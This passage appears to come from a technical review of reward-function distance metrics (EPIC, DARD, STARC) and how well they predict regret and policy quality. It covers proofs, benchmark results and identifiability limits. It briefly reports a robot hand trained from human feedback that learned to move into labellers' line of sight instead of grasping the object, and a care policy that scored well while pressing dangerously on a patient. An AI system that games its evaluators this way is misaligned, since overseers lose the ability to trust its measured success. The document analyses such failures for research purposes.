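where θ is the angle between the projected rewards. Up to 90°, sin θ is at least 2θ/π, so the regret grows at least in proportion to the angle. The angle in turn grows at least in proportion to the STARC distance.

The published proof uses this pair of policies for every angle, but if the rewards are exact opposites, sin θ is 0 and the pair gives no regret. Using the diameter that lies along R₁ for angles above 90° closes this gap. The end of that diameter that is better under R₂ is worse under R₁, so the regret is w times the length of the projected R₁.

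Any two reward distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Let d₁ and d₂ be two such distances, and let r be the worst-case regret as a share of the range. Then L₁d₁ ≤ r because d₁ is complete, and r ≤ U₂d₂ because d₂ is sound. So d₁ is at most (U₂/L₁) × d₂, and swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC.

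That conclusion is limited because the constants can be large and depend on the environment. Two STARC distances can therefore rank the same candidates differently. The numerical guarantee, like EPIC's bound, can also be too loose to be useful. In the two-state example, following the steps of the soundness proof gives an upper bound on regret of about 2.8 times the range, although regret can never exceed the range.

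### Why EPIC's bound is not enough

EPIC's regret bound is correct, but it limits regret relative to the reward's norm, ‖R_A‖, rather than its range. The norm includes rewards that don't affect which policy is better, so it can be large even when the range is tiny.

In the two-state environment, suppose the true reward gives 0.1 for moving from x to y, and the learned reward gives −0.1. Both give 1 if the agent chooses "go to y" in x but stays in x, which never happens. The learned reward ranks all policies in the opposite order to the true one, so an agent that optimises it gets the lowest possible true return. The STARC distance is 1, the maximum. But with uniform distributions over all eight combinations of state, action and next state, the EPIC distance is only about 0.07, because the shared reward of 1 dominates both canonical forms.

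EPIC's bound still holds, but it allows a regret of about 6 when the largest possible regret is 0.1. If we replace 0.1 with 0.01 in both rewards, the EPIC distance falls to about 0.007, but the agent's regret is still the largest possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that similar pairs exist in every environment by taking a reward and its opposite, shrinking both, and adding the same large S'-redistribution to each. EPIC is therefore not sound. It is also not complete, because it can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies alike. DARD isn't complete in every environment either, and nobody has shown that it is sound.

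Skalse and colleagues argue that the range is what matters in practice, because an absolute loss means little unless we know how much reward was available. This is convincing when the environment is fixed. If the environment might change, EPIC's small distance is more reasonable. For example, if "go to y" started failing half the time, choosing it in x would be worth 0.55 on average under the true reward and 0.45 under the learned one, so both rewards would favour the same action. EPIC accounts for such changes, and a distance that does so can't also ignore every reward that is irrelevant in the current environment.

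### Tests on random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict regret in randomly generated environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. They compared 223 measures, nearly all of them combinations of a canonicalisation, a normalisation and a distance, on 49,152 pairs of rewards.

The STARC paper drew each reward's values at random, then sometimes made the reward sparse, rescaled it, shifted it or added shaping. Two rewards generated this way are almost always unrelated, so the paper also moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps and compared the first reward with the reward at each step. It measured regret in both directions, as a share of the range of possible returns, and averaged the two.

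The table gives the correlation between distance and regret. "VAL without averaging" uses the same value function as VAL but doesn't average over next states, so it removes shaping but not S'-redistribution.

| Canonicalisation | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
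| VAL without averaging | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

With L2 norms, which the original EPIC and DARD use, VAL is clearly better than both. Its distance accounts for about 73 per cent of the variation in regret, compared with 61 per cent for EPIC. But the gap narrows when EPIC and DARD can also use other norms, and the best measure overall is not a STARC metric. VAL without averaging, EPIC and DARD all perform best when they weight transitions by their probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has a similar effect to removing S'-redistribution, because impossible transitions get no weight and unlikely ones get little.

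VAL's main practical advantage may be that it is less sensitive than EPIC to the choice of norm. With normalisation, VAL's correlations range from 0.707 to 0.873, while EPIC's fall as low as 0.052. VAL's spread also shows that distances with the same theoretical guarantees can differ noticeably in practice.

Skalse and colleagues point out that eight of the ten best measures use VAL, but those eight amount to only two distinct measures, so the count overstates the evidence. VAL gives the same value for every next state, which means that weighting by transition probability makes no difference after normalisation.

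The experiment also doesn't test the theorems directly, because it measured regret only between optimal policies, while soundness and completeness concern all pairs of policies. The random rewards gave each next state its own independent value, which makes S'-redistribution unusually important. Redistribution would matter less for a reward that depends only on the current state and action, except where a learned reward is wrong on impossible transitions.

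### Estimating values in Reacher

In a large environment, V has to be estimated. Skalse and colleagues did this in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where states have 11 dimensions and actions have two. They trained a neural network to predict the returns of a uniformly random policy, then estimated the distances from sampled transitions. They used the full L2 distance rather than half of it, so 0 means equivalent, about 1.41 means unrelated and 2 means opposite.

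| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances rank the rewards correctly, but their values are inaccurate. The shaped reward is equivalent to the true one, so its distance should be 0, but the estimate is 0.90, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. Skalse and colleagues say the estimates are too large, probably because the calculation makes all noise positive, and they don't consider this a serious problem for ranking rewards. But the estimate for the negative reward is too small. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both results, since they weaken any correlation and move every distance towards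 1.41. Such errors would also make it hard to tell a fairly good reward from a random one. The reward with a second target was only 0.12 closer to the true reward than the random reward was.

EPIC's estimator cancels shaping except for a constant, however small the batch is, because it subtracts averages over the same batch of states and actions from every transition. VAL removes shaping only as accurately as the network has learned V, and a large potential can make V harder to learn.

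Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the amount of computation that value functions require. Comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid the computation of training policies, so they find it "somewhat contradictory" to require an iterative calculation that can take a comparable amount. They also describe STARC's improvement in correlation as marginal.

Skalse and colleagues had already argued that VAL is practical wherever reinforcement learning is, because it needs only samples from the environment and an estimate of V. In small environments, an evaluator can compute the distance exactly in polynomial time. Estimating the value of a fixed policy is also usually easier than finding a good policy, since the agent doesn't have to explore or improve. But the evaluator must estimate V separately for each reward, and the errors can be large even in a fairly simple task such as Reacher.

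### Where the guarantees stop

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions because they rely on all norms being equivalent up to constant factors, which is not true in continuous environments. Skalse and colleagues note that STARC distances are still easy to define and estimate in those environments, but they leave extending the theorems to future work.

A norm has to give some weight to every transition that affects the canonical reward, or two different rewards could have a distance of 0. A finite sample may miss some of those transitions. In PointMaze, EPIC gave the Mirage reward a misleadingly low distance because the samples rarely or never included the mirage, and a STARC distance estimated from the same transitions could be too low for the same reason. The soundness theorem rules out such failures only by assuming that the distance takes every relevant transition into account.

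The dependence on dynamics is a more basic limitation. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper considers rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution in one environment, so their distance there is 0. If the transition probabilities change even in a single state, some pairs of these rewards will be at or arbitrarily close to the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment.

The earlier example shows how a tiny change in transition probabilities can matter so much. The action leads to s₁ with probability 0.8 and to s₂ with probability 0.2, so adding 1,000 to the reward for s₁ and subtracting 4,000 from the reward for s₂ leaves the average unchanged. If the probabilities shift to 0.79 and 0.21, the same adjustment to the rewards lowers the average by 50, which may be far more than any other reward in the environment. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor γ, as long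 as actions affect where the agent goes. EPIC has the same weakness because its canonical form also depends on γ.

These worst cases require redistributions that are very large compared with the rest of the reward. A learned reward with moderate values might transfer well to similar dynamics, but a STARC distance computed in the training environment can't show that it will, because redistributions of any size leave the distance unchanged.

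Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation, since an evaluator interested in a different environment can compute the distance there. This works only if the evaluator can already sample from that environment.

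## Does a small distance to the reference reward predict good behaviour?

On a benchmark, an evaluator can compare a learned reward with a reference reward that stands in for the true one. The benchmark's designers usually wrote this reference by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats a lower EPIC distance to the ground-truth reward as a sign of better reward modelling, and several research groups that reported distances in 2025 and 2026 interpreted them the same way.

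Theory gives little reason to expect good behaviour at the reported distances, most of which are above 0.2. Even in a nine-state grid, EPIC's regret bound was informative only below about 0.003. Distance correlated strongly with regret in the STARC experiments, but those experiments used random environments and optimal policies. For robots and imperfectly trained policies, we have to look at the empirical results and at which reference reward each group used.

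### Smaller distances and better policies

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) presents REDS, a method that learns rewards from videos of robot arms. Each moment of a demonstration is labelled with the subtask under way, such as reaching for a door handle or pulling the door. REDS uses the number of the current subtask as the reward and trains a model to match it by minimising the EPIC distance directly. The table compares REDS with three earlier methods on demonstrations it hadn't seen in training. The first four tasks come from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and the last from FurnitureBench, where a real arm assembles furniture.

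| Task | Reference reward | REDS | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | Hand-written reward | 0.491 | 0.565 to 0.707 |
| Push | Hand-written reward | 0.538 | 0.614 to 0.707 |
| Peg Insert Side | Hand-written reward | 0.467 | 0.581 to 0.699 |
| Sweep Into | Hand-written reward | 0.467 | 0.625 to 0.700 |
| One Leg (furniture) | Subtask labels | 0.071 | 0.600 to 0.704 |

A distance of 0.707 means no correlation, so the weakest of the other methods learned rewards that were essentially uncorrelated with the references. REDS did better, but its Meta-World distances correspond to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56.

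The much smaller furniture distance of 0.071, equivalent to a correlation of 0.99, can't be compared with the Meta-World distances. The furniture reference was the segmentation into subtasks, which REDS was trained on and the other methods were not. The result therefore shows that REDS can reproduce its own training signal on new demonstrations.

REDS also trained better policies. On eight Meta-World tasks, agents generally learned faster from its rewards than from the other learned rewards. In the furniture task, the arm has to pick up a leg, insert it and screw it in. Over 150 episodes of practice, the average number of completed subtasks rose from 1.10 to 2.45 with REDS, but only to 1.25 with VIPER, one of the methods in the table.

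Push is an exception to the pattern. It has the largest REDS distance in the table, but it is one of the tasks where agents did better when trained on REDS than on the hand-written reward. The hand-written reward has a distance of 0 from itself, so the more distant reward was better for training on this task.

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes vision-language models on known regularities of each task. These models can act as rewards by scoring how well an image matches a text description of the goal. In CartPole, for example, where a cart balances a pole, the reward should stay the same when the image is mirrored but change when the image is turned upside down.

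| Task | What the reference reward favours | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Slow rotation of the pole | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| MountainCar | Positions further right, small actions | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reach | Arm close to the target | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| ReposeCube | Cube close to the target orientation | 0.296 | 0.261 |

Policies learned faster from the fine-tuned reward on all four tasks, so distance and performance improved together. In three of the tasks, half the coverage came from a random policy and half from a trained one, which is close to what Gleave and colleagues recommend. In ReposeCube, the coverage consisted of random rotations of the cube.

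The "before" distances come from models that Koussios and colleagues had already trained on the reference reward until a policy could partly solve the task, not from ordinary vision-language models. The later fine-tuning had no access to the reference, but it started from a reward that already resembled it. The study also compares two versions of the same reward, which is easier than ranking rewards from different methods.

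The CartPole reference reward is also odd. The text goal is an upright pole, but the listed reward penalises only the pole's angular velocity, so a motionless pole would get the highest reward at any angle. The listing may contain an error, since the paper elsewhere describes the reward as depending on the tilt.

For *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to construct a reference reward, using runs they collected in five text-based environments, including household tasks and online shopping. Step t of an expert run with T steps gets a reward of t/T, and every step of a random run gets 0. Their method, StateFactory, scores how closely the objects in the current state match the goal. Its average distance to the reference was 0.297, compared with 0.322 for the best language model they asked to judge progress directly. A baseline built only to be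 monotonic reached 0.540, so a reward can partly match this reference without reflecting what the task requires.

The distance uses a correlation computed separately within each run, so it doesn't reflect whether a failed run gets higher rewards overall than a successful one. If the reference reward is 0 throughout a random run, the correlation is undefined without an extra convention.

Adding StateFactory to a language-model agent raised its success rate on household tasks from 34 to 56 per cent. The agent it was compared with had no separate reward signal, so this is evidence that a reward helps, but little evidence on whether a reward closer to the reference helps more. A better test would have been to run the agent in BlocksWorld, a block-stacking task, once with StateFactory and once with the language-model judge, which was closer to the reference there (a distance of 0.363, against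 0.427 for StateFactory). This would have shown whether the closer reward also led to more successes.

The clearest link between distance and behaviour comes from an older paper, *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022). They trained a policy to perform a continuous range of skills, each with its own learned reward. For a new task, they picked the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward. In a simulated reaching task, using EPIC to pick from randomly drawn skills earned 92.5. Testing ten random skills in the environment and keeping the best earned 85.0, and a single random skill earned 16.7. On a flat plane, the skills with the smallest distances went to the goal, and those with the largest went in the opposite direction.

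This was a favourable case for EPIC because the policies had already trained on their own rewards, the samples covered the workspace evenly, and the skills ranged from right to completely wrong. The reference reward also determined the final score. None of these conditions held in the largest recent test.

### Reward search that doesn't approach the reference

In iterative reward design, a language model writes a reward function as code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods. Its reference is the reward function that comes with each environment, which the language model is not shown.

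The researchers tested four methods on MT10, a set of ten Meta-World tasks, and on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They ran each method for five rounds of revision, with ten random seeds per task. After each round, they measured the EPIC distance between the best reward so far and the reference reward.

The language models wrote rewards much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On MT10, the average distance was about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On MuJoCo, the methods' distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

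Revising the rewards didn't generally bring them closer to the reference reward. Between the first round and the last, the distance rose significantly in 10 of MT10's 40 combinations of method and task. It fell significantly in 1, about as many as chance would produce. The average increases were small, at most 0.06 for any method. On MuJoCo, the distance rose by 0.06 and 0.08 for two methods, stayed level for one, and fell by 0.10 for another, mainly because that method's first rewards on two tasks were little better than random.

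Distance to the reference reward also failed to predict which rewards trained successful policies. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on MT10 and +0.08 on MuJoCo. On individual tasks, it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4.

### Why distance and success came apart

These correlations cover only the best reward from each round, and nearly all of these were fairly close to the reference. EPIC easily separated them from random rewards, so it could still tell a good reward from a useless one, but it couldn't rank them. It had the same limitation in the original PointMaze experiment.

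Limited coverage of transitions may explain part of the result. The BIRD researchers sampled 1,024 transitions from policies that could already do the task. Such a sample can miss errors on transitions that a competent policy avoids but a new policy makes while learning, as with Mirage in PointMaze.

The benchmark score also differs from the return under the reference reward. On MT10, the score is the fraction of episodes in which the policy succeeds at some point, while the reference gives partial reward at every step for reaching, grasping and placing. In HalfCheetah, the reference penalises effort, but the score measures only the distance travelled. A reward without that penalty would be further from the reference but might well train a faster runner. EPIC's regret bound applies only to the return under the reference, so even a tight bound wouldn't guarantee a high score.

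The researchers deliberately trained imperfectly, using PPO with default settings on MT10 and MuJoCo, because a stronger algorithm solves several MT10 tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between rewards. Distance can't predict success on those tasks if nearly every reward works. But a weaker algorithm's success depends heavily on how easy a reward is to learn from, which EPIC doesn't measure.

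*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) gives an example of different rewards sufficing for the same task. In Reacher, the reference reward depends only on how far the arm's fingertip is from the target. Some of the imitated experts reached the target with the elbow bent one way, and some with it bent the other way. The paper's method separated the two groups and learned a reward for each. These rewards were on average 0.711 from the reference, no better than unrelated rewards, while a rival method's were closer, at 0.621. Yet the policies from the paper's method earned more task reward than the rival's.

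The distance is large because each reward penalises the other elbow position, while the reference reward does not depend on elbow position. Taking the higher of the two rewards lowered the distance to 0.537. However, both methods train the policy alongside the reward, so we don't know whether the rewards could train a policy from scratch.

### Equivalent rewards can be unequal teachers

Two rewards with an EPIC distance of 0 can still differ in how easy they are to learn from, because EPIC removes potential shaping, which can speed up or slow down learning.

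In the lava task that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, the plain reward and its two shaped versions are equivalent, so the EPIC distance between any two is 0. With the larger of the two fields of view they tried, the results were:

| Reward | Average success over training | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.56 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line distance | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| Shortest path | 0.84 | 28.9% |

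The straight-line potential is −1 at the start and rises to 0 at the goal. It must also be 0 in the lava, because episodes end there. The potential halfway to the goal is −0.5, so an agent there gets a bonus of 0.5 for stepping into the lava, but only about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal.

This advantage disappears over a whole episode. The discounted bonuses add up to 1 whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained agent hasn't learned what the rest of the episode is worth, and the immediate bonus can lead it to step into the lava.

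Shaping can also reward an agent for doing nothing. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with potential −1 earns 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 per step. In the other task, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

The bonus for standing still looked like the explanation, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except where episodes end, which turned the bonus into a penalty. Two of 10 runs with shaping still failed, so the bonus can't be the whole cause. All 10 runs without shaping learned the task. The shortest-path potential helped in one task and may have hurt in the other, where the average difference was not statistically significant.

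The subtask labels in REDS give the same reward from the beginning of a subtask to the end, so a model that matched them perfectly would give the agent no sign of progress in between. Kim and colleagues therefore added a second training objective that makes rewards rise during an expert demonstration. Agents did worse without this objective, even though matching the labels doesn't require it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judge a learned reward by how similarly it and the true reward rank trajectories. They say they aim to produce aligned rewards rather than rewards that can train policies, and for that aim it is reasonable to ignore how easily a policy can learn from the reward. An engineer who has to train a robot needs to test ease of learning separately.

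### When the reference itself is wrong

A small distance to the reference reward predicts good behaviour only if policies that score well on the reference behave well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also covers HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Its reference rewards combine posture, forward speed and low effort. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward. Two of the researchers rated videos of the policies without knowing which method had produced them, and judged all 9 unnatural. Many of the policies flailed as they moved forward.

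The judgments of two raters who knew the study's purpose are weak evidence of what people in general would think. But the researchers also wrote policies by hand that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. So the reference reward is at fault, not just the training.

The researchers didn't report EPIC distances for these tasks, but by definition a learned reward at distance 0 from the walking reference would have the same best policies and would score hopping backwards just as highly. A learned reward that penalised the hopping would have a larger distance, and an evaluator would rank it lower. For the same reason, we can't call the small drift away from the reference on MT10 a deterioration without knowing how good that reference is.

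In Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent human preferences. An evaluator who measured the distance to the reference reward could approve a learned reward that trains a robot to injure people.

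## Why do these metrics need the true reward, and what can they do without it?

EPIC, DARD and STARC each measure the distance between two reward functions. The formulas treat both functions the same way, so an evaluator can compare any two rewards that a program can compute. But the distance measures how correct a learned reward is only if the other reward is the true one.

When Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, they acknowledged that comparing a learned reward with the true one is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) raised this as an objection in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argued that EPIC and DARD can judge a learned reward when the evaluator knows the true one, but that people mostly learn rewards when they don't know it, "making direct evaluation impossible". *Reward Models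 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes the metrics as particularly suitable when a dataset contains ground-truth rewards.

On a benchmark, the distance therefore mainly tests the learning method. A researcher generates demonstrations or comparisons from a known reward, runs the method on them, and measures how close the learned reward is to the original. Trusting the method on a new task then means assuming that real people produce similar data. In PointMaze, for example, all the training data were synthetic, so the distances couldn't reflect mistakes human labellers would have made.

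### Data that fit more than one reward

An evaluator can't use the training data in place of the true reward to estimate the distance when two rewards that aren't equivalent fit the data equally well.

In the earlier two-state environment (with γ = 0.5), R rewards moving from x to y and its rival rewards moving back, but an optimal demonstrator alternates between x and y under both. Suppose the learning algorithm outputs R. Its distance from the true reward is 0 if the true reward is R and 0.45 if it is the rival. The data and the learned reward are the same in both cases, so the distance cannot be calculated from them alone.

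This problem is called partial identifiability. Skalse and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on invariance, worked out how much of the reward remains undetermined even with unlimited data:

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of an optimal demonstrator | Everything except which actions are optimal in each state |
| Behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Shaping and S'-redistribution |
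| Comparisons of trajectory segments, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Comparisons of trajectory segments, without noise | At least the scale and the rewards for impossible transitions, and more in some environments |

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and then acting optimally. It makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more return, so the frequency of each mistake is evidence about the reward. In the two-state environment with β = 3, if R is the true reward, this demonstrator wrongly stays put 12 per cent of the time in x and 27 per cent of the time in y. If the rival is the true reward, the percentages swap. A perfect demonstrator never makes these mistakes, so its behaviour provides less information about the reward.

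Noise makes comparisons more informative for the same reason. Suppose three outcomes are worth either 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. A labeller who never errs ranks them the same way in both cases, but the values matter if the agent has to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a 20 per cent chance of the best one. The certain outcome is worth 1 in both cases, while the gamble is worth 0.4 in the first and 2 in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller picks the best outcome over the middle one 73 per cent of the time in the first case and over 99.9 per cent in the second, so the frequency of these choices is enough to tell the cases apart.

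These results depend on the noise having exactly the assumed form, which is hard to check. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which labellers agreed with one another, or with the researchers, 63 to 77 per cent of the time, and point out that current methods treat such disagreement as noise. If 73 per cent of people prefer one option and the rest prefer the other, the split is treated under the Bradley–Terry model as a difference of 1 in a reward that everyone shares, when there is no single true reward to measure the distance from.

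### Using a stand-in for the true reward

The triangle inequality lets an evaluator use a stand-in for the true reward, as Gleave and colleagues suggest. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the stand-in differs from its distance from the true reward by at most ε. For example, if ε is 0.05, a learned reward that is 0.30 from the stand-in is between 0.25 and 0.35 from the true reward.

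Establishing ε is difficult because it requires values of the true reward. Gleave and colleagues assume that someone can query the true reward a finite number of times and fit the stand-in to the results. Checking the fit with EPIC's estimator takes many more values than one per sampled transition, because the estimator also computes two averages for each transition. With only 100 transitions and 100 state-action pairs for the averages, it uses 100 × (1 + 200) = 20,100 values of the true reward. A slow simulator could supply them, but a human expert probably couldn't, and many of the questions would be about impossible transitions. A stand-in therefore helps when the true reward is slow to evaluate, but not when nobody can evaluate it.

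Gleave and colleagues also suggest that a benchmark's creators could train a stand-in for the true reward on a large human dataset. More data should bring it closer to the labellers' judgements, but those judgements may be wrong. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object in a three-dimensional simulation. The labellers saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object. More labels based on the same flat images would not have corrected this.

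The hand-written reference rewards in benchmarks are also stand-ins for the true reward, usually with an unknown ε. Hopping backwards scores well on HumanoidBench's walking reward, which suggests that ε can be large.

### Agreement and disagreement between learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues also propose training several reward models with different methods or data and grouping them by distance. They argue that "larger clusters are more likely to be correct" because several methods have reached a similar result. This is reasonable if the methods make independent errors, but less so if they make the same ones.

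Suppose each learned reward, after canonicalisation, is the true reward plus an independent error, and the errors all have the same variance. If two learned rewards have a correlation of ρ, each has a correlation of √ρ with the true reward. Two learned rewards that are 0.05 apart have a correlation of 0.995, so each would be only about 0.035 from the true reward.

Now suppose all the learned rewards also share an error that has the same standard deviation as the true reward and is uncorrelated with it. If their independent errors have a tenth of that standard deviation, the learned rewards are still 0.05 apart, but each is 0.38 from the true reward. Training more models with the same shared error would add more rewards that are close to each other but just as far from the true reward.

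The models are likely to share errors when they learn from the same kind of human judgement. Casper and colleagues note that different labellers can make correlated mistakes, and that asking people to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can make them favour evasive answers. They also note that when people judge a learned reward by rating the resulting policy, human approval is both the training signal and the test, so failures of training and evaluation tend to coincide.

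Clustering might have worked in PointMaze, because the regression and preference rewards were both close to the true reward and therefore to each other. But both were learned from synthetic data based on the true reward, so they could be expected to agree. Without such data, an evaluator can't tell whether a tight cluster of learned rewards is close to the true reward.

Gleave and colleagues also suggest inspecting one reward model in a cluster with interpretability methods and using EPIC's regret bound to extend the findings to the others. This avoids inspecting every model, but someone still has to establish that the inspected reward is good, and the bound is so loose that it would be useful only if the models were almost identical.

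Disagreement is more conclusive than agreement. If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, they can't both be within less than 0.2 of the truth, because the triangle inequality gives

0.4 ≤ d(first, true) + d(true, second).

At least one of them is therefore 0.2 or more from the true reward, so its correlation with the true reward is at most 0.92. This holds whatever the true reward is, as long as the evaluator uses the same metric and coverage throughout. The bound doesn't show which reward is worse, and both could be much further from the true reward.

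A large disagreement may be harmless if it comes mostly from impossible transitions, as in Bouncing Balls. An evaluator should check whether the disagreement involves transitions the agent could make before treating it as a fault.

### Comparing a new version with an old one

A developer who retrains a reward model can measure its distance from the previous version. This is useful when retraining was supposed to leave the reward mostly unchanged, for instance after a software update. The distance measures how much the reward changed, but it doesn't show whether the reward improved.

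Suppose the new reward is 0.3 from the old one. If the old reward was within 0.1 of the true reward, the new one is at least 0.2 away from it, so retraining made the reward worse. But if the old reward was 0.3 from the true reward, the new one could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 away, so retraining might have corrected the old errors completely or added new ones. A distance of 0 between the old and new rewards means only that the new one kept whatever errors the old one had.

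The check is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the old version. Even a well-tested old reward may be a poor guide in untested situations, and developers often retrain a model because it has met new situations. The check could also miss a change on transitions that the sample leaves out, like the bonus in Mirage, because such a change would have little or no effect on the distance.

### Considering every reward that fits the data

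The metrics can also support guarantees that hold whatever the true reward is. A theorist considers the set of all rewards that fit the data. Skalse and Abate call the largest distance between any two of them the set's diameter (or, if no pair attains a largest distance, the limit that pairs can approach). If the true reward is in the set, any learned reward from the set is at most one diameter away from it. No learned reward can guarantee a distance of less than half the diameter, because the two members furthest from each other can't both be closer to it than that.

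In the two-state environment, we can calculate the diameter for an optimal demonstrator who always alternates. One reward that fits gives 1 for moving from x to y and a penalty of just under 0.5 for moving back. If the penalty were exactly 0.5, it would cancel the discounted reward for the next move, and an agent at y would be indifferent between moving and staying. Swapping the two values gives another reward that fits. Under the same STARC distance as before (VAL and half the L2 distance), these two rewards are about 0.83 apart, which is the upper limit for any two rewards that fit.

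The calculation also shows that the safest choice is a reward of 1 for every move, in either direction. It is at most 0.47 from any reward that fits the behaviour, and no other choice has a lower maximum. R fits the behaviour equally well but could be up to 0.66 from the true reward. We can calculate all of these numbers without knowing the true reward.

All these rewards have the same best policy, so the diameter of 0.83 is harmless if the agent optimises fully in the same environment. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models of demonstrators generally leave only harmless ambiguity if the agent uses the reward where it was learned. In a new environment, the rewards can have different best policies. For example, if the agent starts at y and can't leave x, it should stay at y under the reward that penalises moving to x, but move to x under the mirror image.

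Watching the demonstrator in this second environment would distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity when each contains information the other lacks. They add that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities within one environment, so data from several environments may help more.

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the STARC diameter is 0, because STARC ignores everything the demonstrator's behaviour leaves undetermined. With unlimited data and a correct model of the demonstrator, the learned reward therefore ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

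EPIC can't give this guarantee, because S'-redistribution can change the EPIC distance between rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that, starting from any reward, S'-redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. Both fit the same behaviour, so a worst-case guarantee with EPIC can be no better than 0.5, even when the algorithm has recovered everything that matters in the environment.

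### A slightly wrong discount factor

The guarantee for STARC assumes that the learning algorithm has the right behavioural model, which is the rule for how the demonstrator's reward leads to its behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* examines what happens if the model is slightly wrong, and one of its theorems concerns the discount factor.

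Suppose the demonstrator discounts later rewards by γ₂ per step, while the algorithm assumes γ₁. The theorem covers every behavioural model in which shaping with the model's own discount factor leaves behaviour unchanged, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ at all, and actions affect where the agent goes in at least one state, then for any ε below 0.5 it is impossible to guarantee that

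d(learned, true) ≤ ε.

This holds no matter how close γ₁ and γ₂ are or which discount factor the STARC distance uses. The paper describes a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by its formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. It is also the distance between a reward that ranks some policies above others and one that ranks all policies equally.

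The paper explains the theorem with three states. An agent starts at s₀ and has to reach s₂, either directly or by way of s₁. Let the algorithm assume γ₁ = 0.95 when the demonstrator actually uses γ₂ = 0.96, and consider three rewards:

| Reward | s₀→s₁ | s₁→s₂ | s₀→s₂ | Detour minus direct route, γ = 0.95 | Detour minus direct route, γ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
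| Shaped for 0.95 | −190 | 200 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Shaped for 0.96 | 192 | −200 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The agent has only one choice to make, so two of these rewards rank all policies either the same way (distance 0) or in opposite ways (distance 1).

Suppose the plain reward is the true one. The demonstrator favours the direct route by 1, and the algorithm looks for rewards that favour that route by 1 at γ = 0.95. The plain reward fits, but so does the reward shaped for γ = 0.95. If the algorithm outputs the shaped reward, an agent that uses the demonstrator's discount factor will take the detour. The distance between the learned and true rewards at γ = 0.96 is 1.

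Measuring the distance at γ = 0.95 instead doesn't solve the problem. If the true reward is the one shaped for 0.96, the demonstrator still favours the direct route by 1, so the algorithm may output the plain reward. At γ = 0.95, these two rewards are also opposites.

The general argument is similar. Let P be a pure shaping term for the demonstrator's discount factor,

P = γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s).

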